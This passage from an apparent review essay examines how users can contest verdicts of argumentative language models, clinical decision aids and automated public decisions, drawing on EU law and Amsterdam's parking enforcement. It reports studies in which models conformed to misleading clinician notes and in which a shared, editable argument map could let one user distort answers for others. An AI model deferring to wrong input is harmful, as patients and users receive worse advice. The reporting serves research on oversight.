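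With an estimated start, the method was roughly as accurate as the alternatives. With a neutral start, where the arguments alone decided the verdict, it was less accurate in 21 of the 22 combinations of model and dataset. This suggests that much of the better version's accuracy came from a starting number given without reasons. These models are old, and newer ones may write better arguments, but the largest model tested still lost 9 points of accuracy with a neutral start.

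The experiments measured how often the system was right before anyone objected. They didn't test whether people's objections made it more accurate, and the researchers left evaluation with people for future work.

### Who decides how strong an objection is?

In the windmill illustration, somebody had to decide to score the user's objection at 0.5. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) presents a public web version of the system in which the user can change an argument's score herself with a slider. She can also add arguments for or against any point, or upload documents for the model to draw on. The program then recalculates the verdict.

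Being able to change an argument's score gives a user a great deal of power. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, a user notices fallacious reasoning in an attacking argument and lowers its score from 0.9 to 0.5, which corrects the verdict from "false" to "true". But the same calculation would apply if she lowered the score of a sound argument because she disliked its conclusion.

The model could score her objection instead, but then she again depends on its judgement of it. More elaborate scoring methods don't seem to help. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025) found that simply asking the model for a score worked better than much more complex approaches.

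*Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) goes further towards giving users control. It defines contesting as finding how to change the weights between arguments so that a chosen conclusion reaches a desired strength, and its algorithm does this effectively on synthetic data. This makes sense for film recommendations, one of the paper's examples, because a viewer is the authority on how much she cares about the acting. For a factual claim, it would automate motivated reasoning by adjusting the weights to reach a verdict the user had already chosen.

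The same kind of calculation is more useful for finding how strong an objection must be to change the verdict. In the windmill illustration, the verdict changes once the supporting argument falls to 0.6, the level of the attacking one. An objection of 0.25 is enough, since 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.6. The user and a sceptical reviewer therefore only have to agree that her objection deserves at least 0.25. When every score is uncertain, that is much easier than agreeing on whether it deserves 0.5 or 0.4.

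Sometimes no set of scores will reflect how experts weigh evidence. In *GroundWork*, Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe an editable map of arguments based on Toulmin's layout, which they demonstrated to four professionals. All four recognised the kinds of argument in it, but they couldn't tell from an argument's place on the map how much it should count. An attorney explained that a Supreme Court ruling takes precedence over rulings from lower courts, and an immunologist gave less standing to papers without peer review. DF-QuAD has no such hierarchy. Five lower-court rulings that each score 0.4 combine to 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92, which would outweigh a Supreme Court ruling that scores 0.9. A lawyer would object to the rule for combining scores, and she couldn't express that objection by moving a slider on an individual argument.

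Vink and colleagues also show that a good objection may call for a different claim instead of the opposite verdict. In a scenario they wrote, a researcher examines whether a redesigned cancer therapy helps patients when added to an existing treatment. The program finds 16 pieces of evidence for this and 4 against, but 12 of the 16 come from laboratory and animal studies. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. The step from mice to patients is a warrant that none of the papers states. Because the program displays it as a separate item, the researcher can question it. She then narrows the claim to one about mice, a correction that a system limited to "true" or "false" could not record.

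People may also come to understand the evidence partly by building such a map themselves. A consultant in the study described learning what was in documents by working through them, and worried about losing control by handing the process over. The four participants watched a guided demonstration and didn't use the program on their own cases, so the study can't show whether the program would have improved their conclusions.

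### Corrections that carry over to other patients

If a user corrects a chatbot's reasoning in one conversation, the chatbot may repeat the mistake with the next user. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) try to prevent this in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* with ArgEval, a system that recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

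ArgEval has a language model read clinical guidelines and build a general map of arguments for and against each treatment. Every argument has conditions, such as the patient's age or the tumour's location. For each patient, the system keeps only the arguments whose conditions hold and uses DF-QuAD to score the treatment. All patients share these maps, so changing an argument affects everyone who meets its conditions.

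The researchers tested this by correcting the recommendations for one patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The system had scored two unsuitable treatments too highly:

- For a high dose of radiotherapy, the map contained correct arguments that a lower dose usually suits elderly patients, but the arguments on the other side outweighed them. The researchers adjusted the scores slightly.
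- For surgery, the system knew which conditions ruled out an operation but didn't recognise that this tumour met them. The researchers clarified two descriptions that it used to interpret patients' details.

Objections to one case raised the share of recommendations that matched the reference answers from 80.1% to 87.8% across 360 invented patients and nine treatments. That is about 250 more matches out of 3,240 recommendations.

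The result shows that a correction can carry over, but the conditions were favourable. Dejl and colleagues made the corrections themselves, knew the reference answers, and deliberately chose a version of the system that performed moderately. The patients were also very alike, since each was a combination of a few possible values for five characteristics. A third of them had tumours in the thalamus, so clarifying when surgery is unsuitable could have fixed up to 120 recommendations. The same language model matched 87.8% of the reference answers when asked directly, without any map. The corrections brought ArgEval up to that level, though the plain model has no shared map in which to store a doctor's correction.

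A mistaken correction would spread as widely as a correct one. Hospitals could let only senior doctors make changes, but if a public chatbot let anyone edit its shared arguments, one user could distort the answers given to others. A reviewer would have to assess each objection before it took effect, and would need the evidence and enough time to do so.

### When a doctor disagrees with a model

*Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) proposes a similar approach to clinical advice in general. In its example, a system recommends a drug because the patient's symptoms match a condition and the drug treats that condition effectively. A doctor could dispute the match, perhaps because she has seen a symptom that the system missed, while accepting that the drug is effective for that condition. The system would then revise its recommendation. The paper describes a design and doesn't report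 any doctors using it.

Doctors might want something more predictable than a conversation with an ordinary language model, because a clinician's input can improve or worsen its answers. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 versions of eight models on 61 published medical cases, with and without simulated notes from a clinician. Notes from an expert, which listed the correct diagnosis among others, led the models to include it 20.4 percentage points more often on average. When the notes omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average, and GPT-4o included it 29.8 points less often. Part of the gain probably came from the models repeating the expert notes.

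In these tests, the notes came with the case and weren't written in response to anything the model had said, so they weren't objections. Lopez and colleagues also simulated disagreements over several turns and found that models ranged from highly conformist to dogmatic. A doctor who doesn't know where her model falls in that range can't tell how much weight to give its agreement.

Explicit signals that the clinician was uncertain restored the accuracy that three models had lost to misleading notes, while preserving the benefit of expert notes. Most research on disclosing uncertainty is about what a model should tell its user, but this result suggests that users should also say how sure they are of an objection.

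### Legal rights to an explanation and a challenge

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Where the law permits such decisions on the basis of a contract or consent, the person affected can ask for human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The article doesn't specify how strong their grounds have to be or when the reviewer must change the outcome.

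A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-203/22 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, including which personal data the check had used and how. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, but explaining how different data would have changed the result might be.

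Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a right to an explanation of decisions that organisations make using output from certain high-risk AI systems, including many of those used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that a person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 also covers decisions that aren't fully automated. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), amendments postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 depends on the Act's classification of those systems, so it may have little practical effect before the first of those dates.

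None of these rules expressly requires an organisation to disclose that its evidence was thin or contradictory. A lawyer could argue that an explanation isn't meaningful if it omits a serious conflict in the evidence, but that is an interpretation. The court's suggestion about different data would help only partly. An applicant who learns that one fewer missed payment would have got her the contract knows how close the decision was, but not that two databases disagree about whether she missed that payment.

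The rules also rarely apply to ordinary chatbot users, because an answer about windmills isn't a decision about the person who asked. That would change if, for example, an employer rejected that person for a job based on a chatbot's reading of conflicting references.

### A parking fine and the reasons behind it

*Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how people handle uncertain evidence in Amsterdam's parking enforcement. Cars with cameras scan number plates, and software checks them against a national register of payments and permits. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, a person checks the plate in four photographs and looks for a reason not to issue a fine, such as unloading. If the photographs leave doubt, the reviewer sends a colleague by scooter to look at the car.

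The reviewer can therefore collect more evidence instead of picking the likelier answer. A driver who still gets a fine has six weeks to appeal through a website that displays the photographs, so she can see what the city relied on. She can also use a free service that objects on her behalf. This help matters because, as Leofante and colleagues note, some researchers doubt that individuals can always contest a decision effectively alone, and propose representatives or group challenges.

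Alfrink and colleagues showed 17 civil servants a video of an imagined camera car designed to be easier to contest. The interviews pointed to problems that better explanations wouldn't solve, including who is represented when the public takes part and whether cities have the capacity to develop and run AI responsibly. The study doesn't show what drivers would need, because the researchers interviewed officials. Leofante and colleagues cite user studies in which the chance to contest affected how fair people thought an AI system was, but a procedure can feel fair without correcting many errors.

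A driver also needs more from the city than an account of how the system worked. Henin and Le Métayer, whose argument Alfrink and colleagues summarise, distinguish an *explanation*, which describes how a system produced its result, from a *justification*, which shows by some outside standard that the result is appropriate. The city could explain that the camera read the plate correctly and that the register showed no payment five minutes later. That explanation could be accurate and the fine still wrong, because the driver was unloading. Her objection is based on the parking rules, so the city has to use those rules to answer it.

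When evidence is uncertain, a decision maker also has to justify how much evidence they considered sufficient. A model might explain accurately that it gave "false" a probability of 69%. Whether 69% is enough to publish that verdict depends on how much harm a wrong one would do, which can't be determined from the model's internal workings. The same question arises for argumentative language models, because their verdict changes at 0.5. Freedman and colleagues chose that threshold as suitable for checking claims and didn't test alternatives. A user who accepts every argument and score behind a result of 0.6 could still object that 0.6 is too weak a basis for the label "true". The map of arguments doesn't include the choice of threshold, so she would have to take her objection to the people who set it.
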